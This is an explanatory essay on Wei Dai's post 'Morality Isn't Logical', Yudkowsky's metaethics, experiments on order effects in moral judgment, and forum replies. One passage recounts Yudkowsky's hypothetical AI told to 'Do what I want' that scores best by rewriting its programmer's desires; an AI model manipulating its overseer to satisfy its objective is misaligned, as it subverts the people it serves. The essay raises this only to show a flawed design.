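# Wei Dai's "Morality Isn't Logical" and the dispute over Yudkowsky's metaethics

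## Yudkowsky's claim that morality is a fixed computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and started LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning. Wei Dai is a computer engineer known for a 1998 proposal for digital money and a longtime contributor to the forum. In December 2012, Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong that morality is logic. Dai replied on 26 December with a three-paragraph post, *Morality Isn't Logical*, objecting that moral reasoning has nothing corresponding to proof.

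Their disagreement is about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. This is separate from the question of which acts are right, since someone can be certain that slavery is wrong without knowing what kind of fact that is. Yudkowsky worked out his answer to the metaethical question in 2008, and "morality is logic" is a later, shorter version of it.

### Rightness as a one-place function

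In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a simple machine that saves children's lives by planning backward from situations in which the child lives. If flipping a switch stops a train from hitting the child, and pulling a string flips the switch, then pulling the string inherits a label from flipping the switch. That label could be called "should", and for the machine it would stand for a single property, leading to the child's survival. Yudkowsky proposes that "should" plays the same role in human planning but stands for a far longer list, including whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, and whether they control their own lives. The list is too long for anyone to write out, and the people who use it every day do not know its contents.

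On this account, moral judgments can be true even though rightness is not a physical property of acts. Yudkowsky compares rightness to the remainder a number leaves after division by five. A mind that knew no arithmetic might still perceive this remainder directly whenever it looked at a group of objects, so seventeen stones would look "remainder two" to it. No physicist could find that quality in the stones, but "remainder two" would be correct and "remainder three" a mistake, because a definite calculation determines the answer.

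That leaves the question of whose list the word refers to. A two-place function would take a person and an act, and apply that person's values to the act. Yudkowsky says that "right" is a one-place function, which takes only the act or situation and already contains the values. He tests the difference by imagining a pill that would make him want to kill people. If "right" were two-place, killing would become right for him after he took the pill, since the function would then use his new, murderous values. If it is one-place, killing does not become right, because the pill changes his brain but not the function. He might well go out and kill, he writes, but then "something other than morality would be controlling my actions." He later called such a function a fixed computation, meaning one particular abstract function that judges situations and does not change when the speaker's desires change.

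Yudkowsky's claim that morality is a fixed computation has to account for the fact that people change their moral views and sometimes improve them. His usual example is slavery. If "right" referred only to the values a person holds today, a slaveholder who came to support abolition would just be using "right" to mean something else, and nobody could say that he had corrected an error. Yudkowsky therefore includes in the computation the arguments that would sway a person who heard them. He can then regard his present values as an approximation of the ones he would hold after hearing all relevant facts and arguments, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent."

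That qualification matters because an approximation needs something to approximate. If the same woman would end up with different values after hearing the same arguments in a different order, there would be at least two endpoints, and no obvious fact about which one her present values approximate. A commenter named Marcello raised this possibility under *The Meaning of Right*. He saw no reason to expect coherence from values that evolution had put together piecemeal, and thought that the order of the arguments, or even a cup of coffee, might determine where somebody ended up.

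### The two calculators

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, summarized the view as the claim that "I should do X" means that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. By "fully informed" he meant knowing the relevant empirical facts and the best philosophical arguments. Yudkowsky rejected this summary, although it looks like a fair paraphrase of the passage on extrapolation, and wrote *Morality as Fixed Computation* in August 2008 to explain why.

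Yudkowsky begins with an imaginary AI designed to follow the principle "Do what I want." Suppose it gives 20 points to a world where the programmer weakly desires X and there are twenty units of it, and 60 points to a world where he strongly desires Y and there are thirty units of it. If X is hard to obtain, the AI does best by altering the programmer until he strongly desires Y, which might be iron atoms. Hardly anyone would look forward to that future and call it good. The design fails because it measures success by whatever the programmer wants, which the AI can change.

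Yudkowsky then simplifies the problem to two calculators on which someone presses 2, + and 3. The first computes the answer to "What is 2 + 3?", so only 5 is correct. The second computes the answer to "What do I output when someone presses 2, + and 3?", so whatever it displays is correct, whether 5 or 700. Yudkowsky holds that people thinking about what is right resemble the first calculator. They want to know what will keep their friends from getting hurt, or how everyone could have more fun. They are not asking "What will I decide to do?", a question that any decision would answer correctly.

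Ord's formula has the same structure as the self-referring calculator. It defines what I should do as what a better-informed version of me would attempt, so whatever that version attempted would be right by definition. For Yudkowsky, "I should do X" means that X is the answer to the question about friends, fun and the rest, and the better-informed version of me is at most a guide to that answer.

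This distinction is harder to maintain than it is in the calculator example, because arithmetic contains no arguments that would revise arithmetic. In the comments, Ord illustrated the difficulty with a hypothetical Mary, who cares only about her own pleasure. Certain arguments would bring her to care about everyone's, and no further argument would move her after that. Yudkowsky answered that the question built into Mary includes both her present aim and her responsiveness to those arguments, and that the ordinary word "should" refers to what the two yield together, which may well be the greatest sum of pleasure for everyone. Ord's formula gives the same result, so the two accounts agree about Mary. They differ only over changes that do not come from arguments, such as the effect of a drug.

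For Yudkowsky, a person's existing morality determines which influences on their values are legitimate. He counted learning a new fact as legitimate but not taking a drug, and he accepted that both of these are moral judgments. Ord raised a harder case, in which someone approves of a first change to their values and, with the new values, approves of a second, but would have condemned the final result by their original values. "Did two good changes make a bad change?" he asked. Yudkowsky replied that this is progress, and that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of modern civilization. So a person's values may change a great deal, as long as they do so from a fixed starting point and in the ways it allows. *Morality as Fixed Computation* describes this as a fixed question "or perhaps a fixed framework."

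Four years before Dai's post, Yudkowsky also acknowledged that it was uncertain where moral reasoning would end up. He would not define the end point as the state of having heard all relevant arguments, because "relevant" already assumes a division between good and bad influences. Human beings are also not especially coherent, and he thought it possible that hearing things in different orders "would send us into distinct attractors", meaning separate sets of views on which a person's thinking might settle.

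### The charge of relativism

Several readers thought this amounted to relativism. Allan Crossman, commenting under *The Meaning of Right*, called the function "Morality_8472". He agreed that it has a definite meaning and that what it implies about any act is an objective matter, but he did not see why anyone should choose it over Morality_11283. He concluded that Yudkowsky had produced "another type of anti-realist relativism." Ord observed that "should", at least in his own summary, depends on the judge, so one person could correctly judge that Smith should do something while another correctly judged that he should not.

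Yudkowsky replied that Crossman's question already contained the word "should", and asked what the word referred to if not to Morality_8472 or some other morality. He argued that nobody can choose among moralities without a morality to choose by. In a comment under *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good* (2008), he described his metaethics as "real and objective, just not universal." It is objective because no one's opinion, including his own, affects what the function returns. It is not universal because a mind that cared only about the number of paperclips would compute a different function, and moral arguments need not persuade it.

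This dispute is partly about what "relativism" means. Crossman took it to be the position that no universal standard exists for assessing a moral claim, and Yudkowsky does not claim to have a standard that binds every possible mind. In the everyday sense, relativism means that whatever a person thinks is right is right for that person, and the pill example shows that Yudkowsky is not a relativist of that kind. Under either definition, his account leaves some possible disagreements unresolved. Another commenter imagined Bob, whose deepest standard is satisfying preferences, and Sally, who follows only rules that a rational agent could will for everyone. Both are fully informed, and neither will change position. Each has a different one-place function, and Yudkowsky's account gives no grounds for calling either one truer. He expected such cases to be uncommon among neurologically normal humans,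 who share most of their psychology, and he doubted that many present disagreements are beyond resolving. That is an empirical prediction, and he said himself that a million years of thought might or might not bring two people closer together.

### Physics, logic and a pie

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in December 2012 with *By Which It May Be Judged*, the post that provoked Dai. He wanted to show that a world of only physics and logic still has room for morality. The title comes from Terry Pratchett's novel *Hogfather*, in which Death tells his granddaughter Susan to grind the universe to powder and find one atom of justice in it. Yudkowsky gives the answer he thinks she should have given. If a table holds one heap of two apples and another of three, the product of the two numbers is six, although nobody would find a 6 by grinding up the table. The apples are physical and multiplication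 is logical, and the statement about the product needs both. For Yudkowsky, every meaningful statement is about physical things, logical things, or a mixture of the two.

Yudkowsky's moral example is a pie that three people come across at the same moment in unclaimed territory. Zaire wants all of it. Yancy thinks a third each is fair. Xannon thinks a fair division would give equal weight to everybody's idea of what is fair. Yudkowsky sides with Yancy. With no differences in work or need to consider, fairness reduces to a procedure for dividing something equally, which gives each person a third of the pie. Xannon's proposal fails in the same way as the self-referring calculator. If "fair" means whatever people think is fair, they have nothing yet to think about. Zaire might complain that Yudkowsky is winning by definition, but Yudkowsky compares his starting point to the axioms of arithmetic,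 which establish that the conversation is about numbers.

In less tidy cases, he says, a disagreement about fairness may have any of three sources. First, people can share the same axioms but misapply them. If there is only enough pie to keep one of the three alive, someone whose principles imply drawing lots may wrongly conclude that they should still cut it into thirds, even though all three would then starve. Second, people can be wrong about the physical facts, thinking that there are two pies, or that Zaire has no experiences and so does not matter. Third, they may attach different functions to the word "fair", in which case they want different things but are not disagreeing about a common subject. The list assumes that each person has a definite function in mind. It does not clearly cover a man whose settled idea of fairness would depend on which argument he heard first. He need not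 have miscalculated or got his facts wrong, and it is not clear that he has attached any one function to the word.

Yudkowsky moves from fairness to rightness in general by borrowing from Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Atheists have long used a version of this question to argue that morality does not come from God, since a command from God to slaughter babies would not make the slaughter good. Yudkowsky extends the argument to everything physical. If a stone tablet listed what is right, recarving it would not make killing babies good, and neither would any other rearrangement of matter. He concludes that what is right does not depend on the physical state of anything. Since he holds that physics and logic are all there is, right must be "a logical thingy rather than a physical thingy".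 He adds that the mark of a logical truth is that nobody can coherently picture a world in which it is false.

The argument depends on the two-way division behind it. Rob Bensinger, who defended Yudkowsky in the comments on *Morality Isn’t Logical*, argued more cautiously that if "fairness" denotes anything, it must denote something abstract, since fairness is not located anywhere. A reader who thinks that moral words, like "unicorn", denote nothing can agree about the tablet and still reject the argument's conclusion.

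Bensinger's wording also shows how little Yudkowsky means by "logical". In formal logic, a proof derives a statement from stated axioms by stated rules, and a machine could check each step. Logicians also want a system to be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Bensinger took Yudkowsky's "logical" to mean roughly "abstract", which would make difficulty, the average South African male and the legal system of Switzerland logical too. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted something slightly stronger, in which axioms narrow down a range of possible models. The axioms are easy to state for three people dividing a pie, but he offers none for rightness as a whole. Instead he quotes the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things worth having, from life and knowledge to friendship and adventure. When he writes that moral judgment is "logic all the way down",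 he is saying what sort of object rightness is. The pie example makes this claim sound stronger than it is, because anyone can check a division by three, while nobody has a comparable calculation for the function that "right" is supposed to name.

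## Dai's argument that moral reasoning does not work like proof

Dai's objection concerns how people reason about morality, and not what sort of object rightness is. By "logical" he means the sense in which mathematics is logical and literary criticism is not. The argument of *Morality Isn’t Logical* has five steps:

1. Every system of logic that Dai knows of has a concept of proof and a method for checking, with high certainty, whether an argument is a proof.
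2. If the logic is consistent, someone who has checked a proof need not worry that another proof will establish the opposite.
3. Moral reasoning has no such method, and people constantly make moral arguments that other moral arguments reverse or call into question.
4. Moral reasoning therefore probably, or at least plausibly, lacks the good properties of a well-built logic. One of these is very basic: considering the same arguments in a different order, or in a different mood, does not lead a person to entirely different conclusions.
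5. For all anyone knows, a person reasoning about fairness may be taking a "random walk" from one conclusion to the next, depending on which arguments happen to come up.

The claims about logic are hardly controversial. A student who reads proofs that there are infinitely many primes and that the square root of two is irrational ends up with the same two theorems whichever proof she reads first. If she misreads a line, someone can point out the mistake.

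A subject can lack proofs without its conclusions depending on the order in which people consider the evidence or arguments. A detective cannot prove who committed a burglary, but if she weighs a fingerprint and a broken alibi by the rules of probability, she will end up equally confident whichever she learned about first. Dai's claim about order therefore needs evidence beyond the fact that moral reasoning has no proofs. He words the claim cautiously, with "likely" and "for all we know".

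### A warning about connotations

In the comments, Dai says only that nobody yet knows how to reason carefully about morality, and that it may turn out to be impossible. He is not sure what "morality is logic" means and finds a problem with each reading he can think of, but he does not accuse Yudkowsky of claiming outright that people who think about morality are doing logic.

The claim that morality is logical might mean that a person's moral thinking can be described as an algorithm and studied logically. Dai agrees with that, but the same could be done with a person's thinking about novels, so literary criticism would be logic too. The claim might instead mean that people's moral reasons amount to a consistent, still unknown set of axioms. That would set morality apart from literary criticism, but Dai told Yudkowsky that it "seems too strong given our current state of knowledge."

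Dai worried that readers might accept the weak claim and then expect morality to behave like logic. He advised anyone who came across the phrase "morality is logic" to remember that morality isn't logical. He suspected that Yudkowsky had made this mistake himself by assuming "at least at one point" that the order of arguments would not matter. This is only partly fair, since Yudkowsky had said in 2008 that hearing arguments in different orders might lead people to different views. But when Bensinger explained that Yudkowsky counts sufficiently careful abstract reasoning as logical, Dai reasonably replied that careful reasoning must at least be insensitive to order and mood. He asked whether Yudkowsky had shown that moral reasoning meets this condition.

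### Multiply or divide

Dai's post originally gave no example of one moral argument reversing another. He later added links to two essays that use the same idea in opposite ways.

The first is Yudkowsky's "Circular Altruism", which has a later version called *Feeling Moral*. Yudkowsky asks the reader to choose between saving 400 lives for certain and a 90 percent chance of saving 500. He says most people choose the certainty, although the gamble saves 450 lives on average. If he describes the same options as 100 certain deaths and a 10 percent chance of 500 deaths, most people prefer to gamble. He concludes that people should "shut up and multiply", meaning that they should do the arithmetic on such choices instead of consulting their feelings.

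In the second essay, "Shut Up and Divide?", Dai points out that the arithmetic also works in the other direction. People care a lot about one person in trouble, but not a million times as much about a million people. Yudkowsky dealt with this mismatch by scaling up his concern for individuals into an enormous concern for humanity. Dai noticed that his own concern for humanity was limited and decided that it made little sense to care much about random individuals he heard of.

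Some invented numbers make the conflict clearer. Suppose a woman would give 100 hours of her time to save one stranger's life, and feels that saving a million strangers would be worth 1,000 hours. She also believes that the value of saving lives is proportional to their number. If h(n) is the number of hours she should give to save n lives, she believes three things:

- h(1) = 100
- h(1,000,000) = 1,000
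- h(n) = n × h(1)

These beliefs cannot all be true. If she keeps proportionality and her feeling about the single stranger, a million lives are worth 100 × 1,000,000 hours, or more than 11,000 years, so she should give all the time she has. If she keeps proportionality and her feeling about the million, one life is worth 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 hours, or 3.6 seconds. Both deductions are valid. She has to give up one of her beliefs, but logic does not determine which one. Dai also mentions that she could keep both feelings and give up proportionality.

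The order in which the woman hears the arguments can change her conclusion even if every deduction is valid. Suppose she drops a feeling as soon as a valid argument conflicts with it, and never takes it back. If she hears the argument for multiplying first, she gives up her judgment that a million lives are worth 1,000 hours and values a stranger's life at 100 hours. The argument for dividing starts from the judgment she gave up, so it will not persuade her later. If she hears the argument for dividing first, she gives up the 100 hours and values a stranger's life at 3.6 seconds, and the argument for multiplying will not persuade her for the same reason. If she instead listened to both arguments before revising anything, their order would make no difference, but she would still have to choose between them.

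Real people have more than three beliefs, and some of the others may favor one side. Dai returned to the problem in *Questioning the Foundations of EA* (2022), a post addressed to effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways to help others. One reader replied that human feelings evolved in groups of a few hundred people at most, so people should trust their small-scale feelings and extend them to larger numbers. Dai answered that early humans could also affect neighboring tribes, and evolved to care much less about them. Another reader often had no desire to help strangers but wanted to have that desire, and had no wish to be more indifferent.

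The wish to care more is a better reply than the appeal to evolution, because it is a reason for multiplying and there is no parallel reason for dividing, but it applies only to people who have that wish. Dai said that he was not arguing for dividing, only that "we are confused and should be uncertain." His example shows that valid deduction from the woman's three starting beliefs does not settle what she should do, though her other moral beliefs might settle it if she took them all into account.

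### A syllogism about lying

Dai supplied the two links in response to a commenter's objection that moral proofs are easy to produce. The commenter's example was that every act of lying is morally prohibited, this act would be a lie, and so this act is morally prohibited. Anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion, whatever their mood. People may waver over the premises, the commenter said, but that is true in every subject. Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, also starts from unproved premises, "and that's as logical as can be."

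The objection is right about validity, since the arguments for multiplying and dividing are both valid. Dai went too far in listing validity among the things that moral reasoning probably lacks. But almost any subject can contain valid arguments. Another commenter gave an example from literary criticism: the made-up author Wulky Wilkinsen shows colonial alienation, authors who show colonial alienation are post-utopians, so Wilkinsen is a post-utopian. If containing valid arguments made a subject logical, literary criticism would be logical too.

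The syllogism about lying also shows how moral arguments can be reversed. A third commenter imagined a prisoner whose Al Qaeda guard wants the launch codes for America's nuclear weapons. Most people would think it better to lie to the guard, and would conclude that the rule against lying has exceptions. The original commenter protested that a gut feeling cannot disprove anything unless it amounts to a valid argument with true premises. But this feeling is easy to restate as a valid argument: lying to this guard is permissible, so not every lie is prohibited. That argument is as valid as the original syllogism, so the dispute is over whether the rule or the judgment about the guard is more credible.

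The comparison with arithmetic is harder to answer, because mathematicians do not prove their axioms either. But they can often leave the choice of axioms open. If they replace Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, they get a different geometry, and they can study both. The woman with 100 hours to spare cannot both multiply and divide, because she has to do something with the hours. Dai did not exempt mathematics entirely. When Bensinger asked him for another subject in which careful reasoning might be impossible, he suggested the question of which sets really exist. But people can do arithmetic without answering it.

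### Experiments on order and mood

The example of the 100 hours shows how order could matter. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman investigated whether it does in practice. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they presented pairs of moral cases to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, and varied which case came first.

One pair comes from the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man in front of the boxcar. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. Among philosophers, 54 percent gave the two acts the same rating if they saw Switch first, and 73 percent if they saw Push first. The figures for other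 academics were 55 and 71 percent. Most people object to pushing the man whichever case they see first, but they are less sure about flipping the switch and tend to judge it more harshly if they have just condemned the push.

After all the cases, participants said whether they accepted the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62 percent of philosophers accepted it if they had seen Switch first, and 46 percent if they had seen Push first. The experiment also included a pair of cases about moral luck, such as two equally drunk drivers of whom only one hits somebody. Seventy percent accepted the doctrine when the order of both pairs favored treating the cases differently, and 28 percent when it favored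 treating them alike. This is the finding closest to Dai's claim. The doctrine is a general principle, and everyone had seen the same cases before answering, so neither group had information that the other lacked.

A larger experiment, reported in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), did not reproduce the earlier effect. It recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Among the philosophers, 59 percent accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first, and 62 percent after seeing it second. The result is precise enough to make an effect as large as the earlier 16 points unlikely under the new conditions. But those conditions differed from the original ones in several ways, and only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original, too few to tell whether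 the first finding was a fluke.

The effect on individual cases did reappear. On a scale where 7 is the worst rating, participants gave flipping the switch an average of 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. The average for pushing the man moved only from 5.5 to 5.2. Philosophers, including those who claimed expertise on the trolley problem, showed about the same effect as everyone else. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half the participants to think of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe the case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but order affected them just as much.

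The same questionnaire included choices like the one in Yudkowsky's essay, between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would die, and 32 percent chose it when they were described by how many would be saved. Yudkowsky was right that wording can reverse people's preferences, and training in philosophy does not prevent it.

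Dai's claim about mood gets much weaker support. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention an experiment by Kevin Tobia and colleagues in which a "clean" smell of disinfectant influenced philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's, but in a different direction. The experiment tested a smell rather than a mood, and an effect that changes direction between groups is hard to interpret.

Even the stronger results on order do not directly test Dai's claim, because the experiments vary the order of cases and he was talking about the order of arguments. They also record single judgments, which participants typically made in well under two minutes, so they do not show what somebody would conclude after years of reflection.

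The philosopher Regina Rini makes a related criticism in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*. She distinguishes passing reactions from what John Rawls called considered judgments, which people hold with confidence and which remain stable over time. Philosophers try to build their theories on considered judgments. Most of them already know the trolley problem, so a philosopher with a considered judgment about it could remember that judgment, and the order of the cases should not change what they remember. Rini suspects that the philosophers whose answers shifted had no settled view to remember. She argues only that these experiments have not tested whether philosophers are better judges, not that they are.

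The 2015 experiment was partly a response to this criticism. Participants reported whether they had held a stable opinion about the trolley problem beforehand. Forty percent of the philosophers said yes, and order affected them no less than the others. Schwitzgebel concluded that many philosophers have unstable opinions without knowing it. Rini replied that people dislike calling their professional opinions unstable, so their self-reports are not a good test. Asking the same philosophers again some months later would be a better test.

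Dai's argument hardly depends on whether philosophers are less affected by order than other people. One commenter under his post attributed the influence of order to framing effects and other biases, which are present in every subject but less visible in mathematics "because proofs leave little wiggle room". This is close to Dai's own point that morality lacks this protection. The experiments support him to the extent that fifteen seconds of reflection and a doctorate in philosophy do not seem to protect people from the influence of order.

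There is a little evidence about longer periods of thought. In a comment on *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, the philosopher Mike Otsuka suggested that the order of cases might have influenced his whole profession. In one version of the trolley problem, the side track loops back toward the five people, so diverting the boxcar saves them only because it hits the one person and stops. Many moral philosophers think it permissible to divert the boxcar in this case. Otsuka wondered whether they think so because Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced the looping track, presented it together with the ordinary Switch case. He had taught a looping case to undergraduates right after a case like Push, before they had heard of Switch, and most of those who gave an opinion thought it wrong to kill the one person. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary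 look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relationship between authors' final views and the order in which they presented the cases.

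## Replies on whether morality has an exact definition still to be found

Several commenters on *Morality Isn't Logical* argued that moral words might have exact definitions that nobody has worked out, even if the order of arguments influences everyone who thinks about morality today. Such a definition could exist without anyone being able to find it, so arguing that one exists does not settle whether careful moral reasoning is possible.

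### Making moral words precise

Bensinger divided Yudkowsky's view into three theses. The first, about meaning, is that precise versions of "fairness", "harm" and "obligation" are reasonable candidates for what those words mean. Replacing a vague everyday concept with a precise one that stays close to its ordinary meaning is called regimentation, and Bensinger's examples were defining "dog" by a genome and "hot" by thermodynamic thresholds. The second, about metaphysics, is that the precise versions require only sets, functions and causal relations, not divine commands. The third is that people benefit from continuing to talk in moral terms, provided they use the precise versions.

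Another commenter noted that many metaethical theories, including those of the philosophers Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and Frank Jackson, share all three theses. The theses therefore don't specially support Yudkowsky's view that morality is a fixed computation. Dai could think of no objection to the second and third theses if he granted the first, so the remaining question was whether anyone can make moral words precise.

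Bensinger offered, as an example, a function that turns unequal distributions among equally deserving people into equal ones. The function specifies the division precisely, but somebody still has to decide who is equally deserving. Dai thought that moral words were unusually hard to define precisely. He added that the reasoning people use to choose a precise definition differs in kind from the reasoning they use once they have one.

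A joke from elsewhere in the thread illustrates this. One commenter recalled a mock theorem for mathematics students that every whole number is interesting. If some numbers were dull, one of them would be the smallest, and being the smallest dull number would make it interesting. The commenter told it as a warning against applying rigorous logic to a quality nobody has defined. Someone replied that "interesting" could be defined, perhaps as having a few distinctive historical or mathematical facts attached. But whether the proof still works then depends on whether "it is the smallest dull number" counts as one of those facts, which logic alone can't settle.

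Dogs are an easier case, because a biologist can discover how they resemble one another without asking what anybody values. Dai cited Yudkowsky's older essay "Unnatural Categories" to argue that reasons for action cannot be reduced in the same way.

### The Pythagoreans

Bensinger thought Dai was blaming morality for the failings of the people who discuss it. He compared today's moralists to the Pythagoreans, the ancient Greek school that revered numbers. They had no rigorous definition of a number, and he thought it plausible that their answers sometimes varied with their state of mind or the wording of a problem. They also disagreed about whether irrational numbers, such as the square root of two, exist. Later mathematicians still made the concept of number precise.

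The comparison shows that a subject can be exact while the people discussing it are confused. The philosopher James Franklin makes a similar point in *On the Parallel Between Mathematics and Morals*, where he says that the laws of arithmetic don't prevent a person from adding up debts and writing down the wrong answer, by mistake or on purpose. But Bensinger chose a subject that people did eventually make precise, and the Pythagoreans' confusion would have looked much the same if nobody had.

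He also conceded more than the analogy suggests, writing that the moralists' concepts would need sharpening before their questions could have determinate answers, "even in principle". On Yudkowsky's account, "right" already refers to a fixed function, so the answers are determinate now, whether or not anyone knows them. But if sharpening the concepts makes the answers determinate, two people could sharpen "fairness" differently and get different answers without either misdescribing something that existed before.

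Dai repeated that careful moral reasoning might just not be possible yet, and Bensinger asked for an example of a similarly complex subject in which careful reasoning had proved impossible. He thought even theology was not an example, because theologians had reasoned carefully about slightly more precise versions of religious concepts, and their problem was that the concepts referred to nothing real. Dai said he did not know how to prove that careful reasoning was impossible in a subject, and offered the question of which sets really exist only as a possible example.

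He mentioned large cardinals, which are infinite sets so big that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot prove that any exist. Mathematicians can prove a good deal about what follows if large cardinals exist, but those proofs do not settle whether to believe that they do. So even in mathematics, people can have a precise system and still not know how to answer the question they hoped it would settle. This example supports Dai better than theology supports Bensinger, although it shows only that the question is hard, not that it will stay unanswered.

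Another commenter found the lack of progress in moral theory disheartening, since people had worked on it for longer than mathematics had existed. He argued that people who get their mathematics badly enough wrong suffer for it. If morality were similar, he would expect societies with a more correct morality to do visibly better, and he saw no evidence of that. One reply was that the number line is among the simplest structures, while human preferences are among the most complex. Another was that what counts as a society "doing better" is partly a moral question. Both replies seem right, but they make the Pythagoreans a less hopeful precedent. The first implies that morality is much harder to make precise than number was, and the second means that moral theorists lack a practical check that mathematicians had.

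Bensinger also compared morality with decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and preferences. He argued that if theorists can make one person's preferences precise, they can do the same for people in general and then pick out the preferences that people regard as moral. Dai replied that nobody has an exact definition of correct choice either, but that people looking for one can reasonably expect it to be simple. This helps the search, because a short rule that handles every known case is unlikely to do so by luck. People looking for a definition of morality can't expect a simple one if human values are as complex as Yudkowsky believes.

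Bensinger objected that complex values are just as much of a problem for a theory of how individuals should pursue their own preferences. That is true if the theory has to list the preferences, but Dai was apparently thinking of the rule for choosing, which could stay simple whatever anyone prefers.

Bensinger also offered five possible meanings of "morality". One was the procedure that would produce the best balance of good over bad experience, and another was the procedure that would best satisfy preferences. These two can conflict, since someone may prefer a hard life of achievement to a pleasant one. Dai said he meant what a person "really ought, all things considered, to do", so far as this depends on values. A person who wonders which of the two procedures to follow is asking about morality in Dai's sense, and she still won't know which to follow after making both more precise.

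### Yudkowsky's effective description

Yudkowsky liked Bensinger's division, but he separated two ideas that the phrase "careful reasoning" combines. One is being logical, which for him means using axioms to narrow down models. For example, the axiom that every number has a next number also fits the hours on a clock face, where 1 follows 12. Adding the axiom that the first number does not follow any other number rules out the clock.

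The other idea is effectiveness, which means that a description is exact enough to be applied step by step, without relying on the user's own intuitions. Yudkowsky gives fear as an example of something that lacks an effective description if it is taken to be irreducible. Someone who thinks of fear that way can predict what will frighten other people only by consulting his own fear. With an effective description, a person who had never been afraid could make the same predictions.

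Yudkowsky said that in his own moral arguments he generally appeals to "implicit and hopefully shared reasons-for-action" and does not derive anything from axioms. He claimed that these reasons have an effective description, and that any idealized version of them would too, but he did not claim to have an effective description of morality.

Dai asked whether this meant that Yudkowsky's actual moral arguments were not careful enough to count as logical. He also thought the claim about effective descriptions had the same two readings as "morality is logic", one too weak and the other too strong. The weaker reading rules out little, as the example of the woman with 100 hours to give shows. A computer could follow her rule for revising beliefs, so her moral thinking has an effective description, even though her conclusion depends on which argument she hears first.

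Idealizing her does not remove the difficulty, because even if she heard both arguments first, she would need a rule for choosing between them. That rule could be exact whether it favored her concern for the single stranger or her feeling about the million. The stronger reading, that morality has a consistent set of unknown axioms, would exclude contradictory answers, but Yudkowsky does not argue for it in his comment.

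Dai then said that Yudkowsky's theory seemed to have four parts: moral arguments, implicit reasons for action, effective descriptions of those reasons, and a final utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how good it is. He asked what type of thing each part was and what algorithm would lead from the first two to the others.

Decision theory shows what he wanted. In its standard form, the expected utility of an act a is

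EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum covers every possible outcome o. P takes an act and an outcome and returns the probability of that outcome, U takes an outcome and returns its value, and the agent chooses the act with the highest total. Nobody needs to know the actual probabilities and values to see how the parts fit together.

Suppose that a moral argument is a function that takes a set of beliefs and returns a revised set. Let s be the woman's starting beliefs, M the argument for multiplying and D the argument for dividing. Once she has accepted M, D has no effect on her, and the reverse is also true:

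- D(M(s)) = M(s)
- M(D(s)) = D(s)

Since M(s) and D(s) differ, the order matters. A complete theory would have to say which order is correct, or replace her way of revising beliefs with one that gives the same result in either order. Dai allowed that he might be asking for too much, and that Yudkowsky might only be naming the parts a finished theory would need. On that reading, Yudkowsky's reply describes a research project but gives little reason to think anyone could complete it.

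### What X would say

Another commenter took "morality is logic" to mean that people who talk about morality are talking about a mathematical object. On this reading, they know the object only through their intuitions, so they cannot fully describe it or prove much about it. They have to reason about it with uncertainty, as people do when they conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. The commenter thought the moral theorems within reach were mostly dull or disputed. One of the dull ones is that killing someone without their permission is wrong when nothing is to be gained.

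Dai asked how a superintelligence with no technical limits would define this object. The commenter suggested extracting from a human brain what the person means by "morality", most simply by simulating what the person would say after hearing every possible moral argument. However, the simulated person might go insane from hearing them all, and some of the "arguments" might be manipulation.

Dai set those problems aside and objected to the definition itself. Suppose Alice learns that "foobar" means whatever X would say about foobar after hearing every argument, and that X is an exact description of Alice. Whatever she finally says is what X would say, so it must be correct. She therefore has nothing to reason about and may as well say anything, like the calculator that is right whatever it displays.

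The commenter replied that this confuses a way of finding foobar with a definition of it. Suppose "foobar" already means the set {1, 2, 3}, both to Alice and to the people studying her. X would say {1, 2, 3}, so consulting X gives the right answer. But if X had said {4, 5, 6}, foobar would still have been {1, 2, 3}. In programming, a pointer is a stored address of something else. Alice's mind contains a pointer to the set, and "what X would say" is a pointer to Alice's pointer. Other people can follow the two pointers to the set, but if Alice replaced her pointer with the second one, it would lead only back to itself.

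This answers Dai's paradox, but only because the example starts by giving Alice a set to point to. Dai asked for the moral counterpart of {1, 2, 3}, a definition that does not mention what X would say. He argued that without one, nobody could show that moral reasoning is uncertain reasoning about a mathematical object rather than a random walk or something else. Such an object could still exist, since people reasoned successfully about numbers long before they could define them, but without a definition the commenter needed some other reason for confidence.

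The commenter could not give a short definition but was sure they meant something when they talked about morality, because otherwise they would have no reason to care so much about right and wrong. They thought the meaning was presumably mathematical, because the set of good things stays the same whatever the facts are. But caring about morality does not show that there is a single fixed thing to care about. The woman with 100 hours cares about strangers both before and after she hears an argument, but what she is willing to do for them changes.

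The commenter admitted that moral reasoning might be a random walk in which each argument permanently changes a person's intuitions, so that afterwards "you're not even talking about the same thing". The commenter described these changes as nondeterministic, but they need not be, since the woman's rule is deterministic and still leads to different results.

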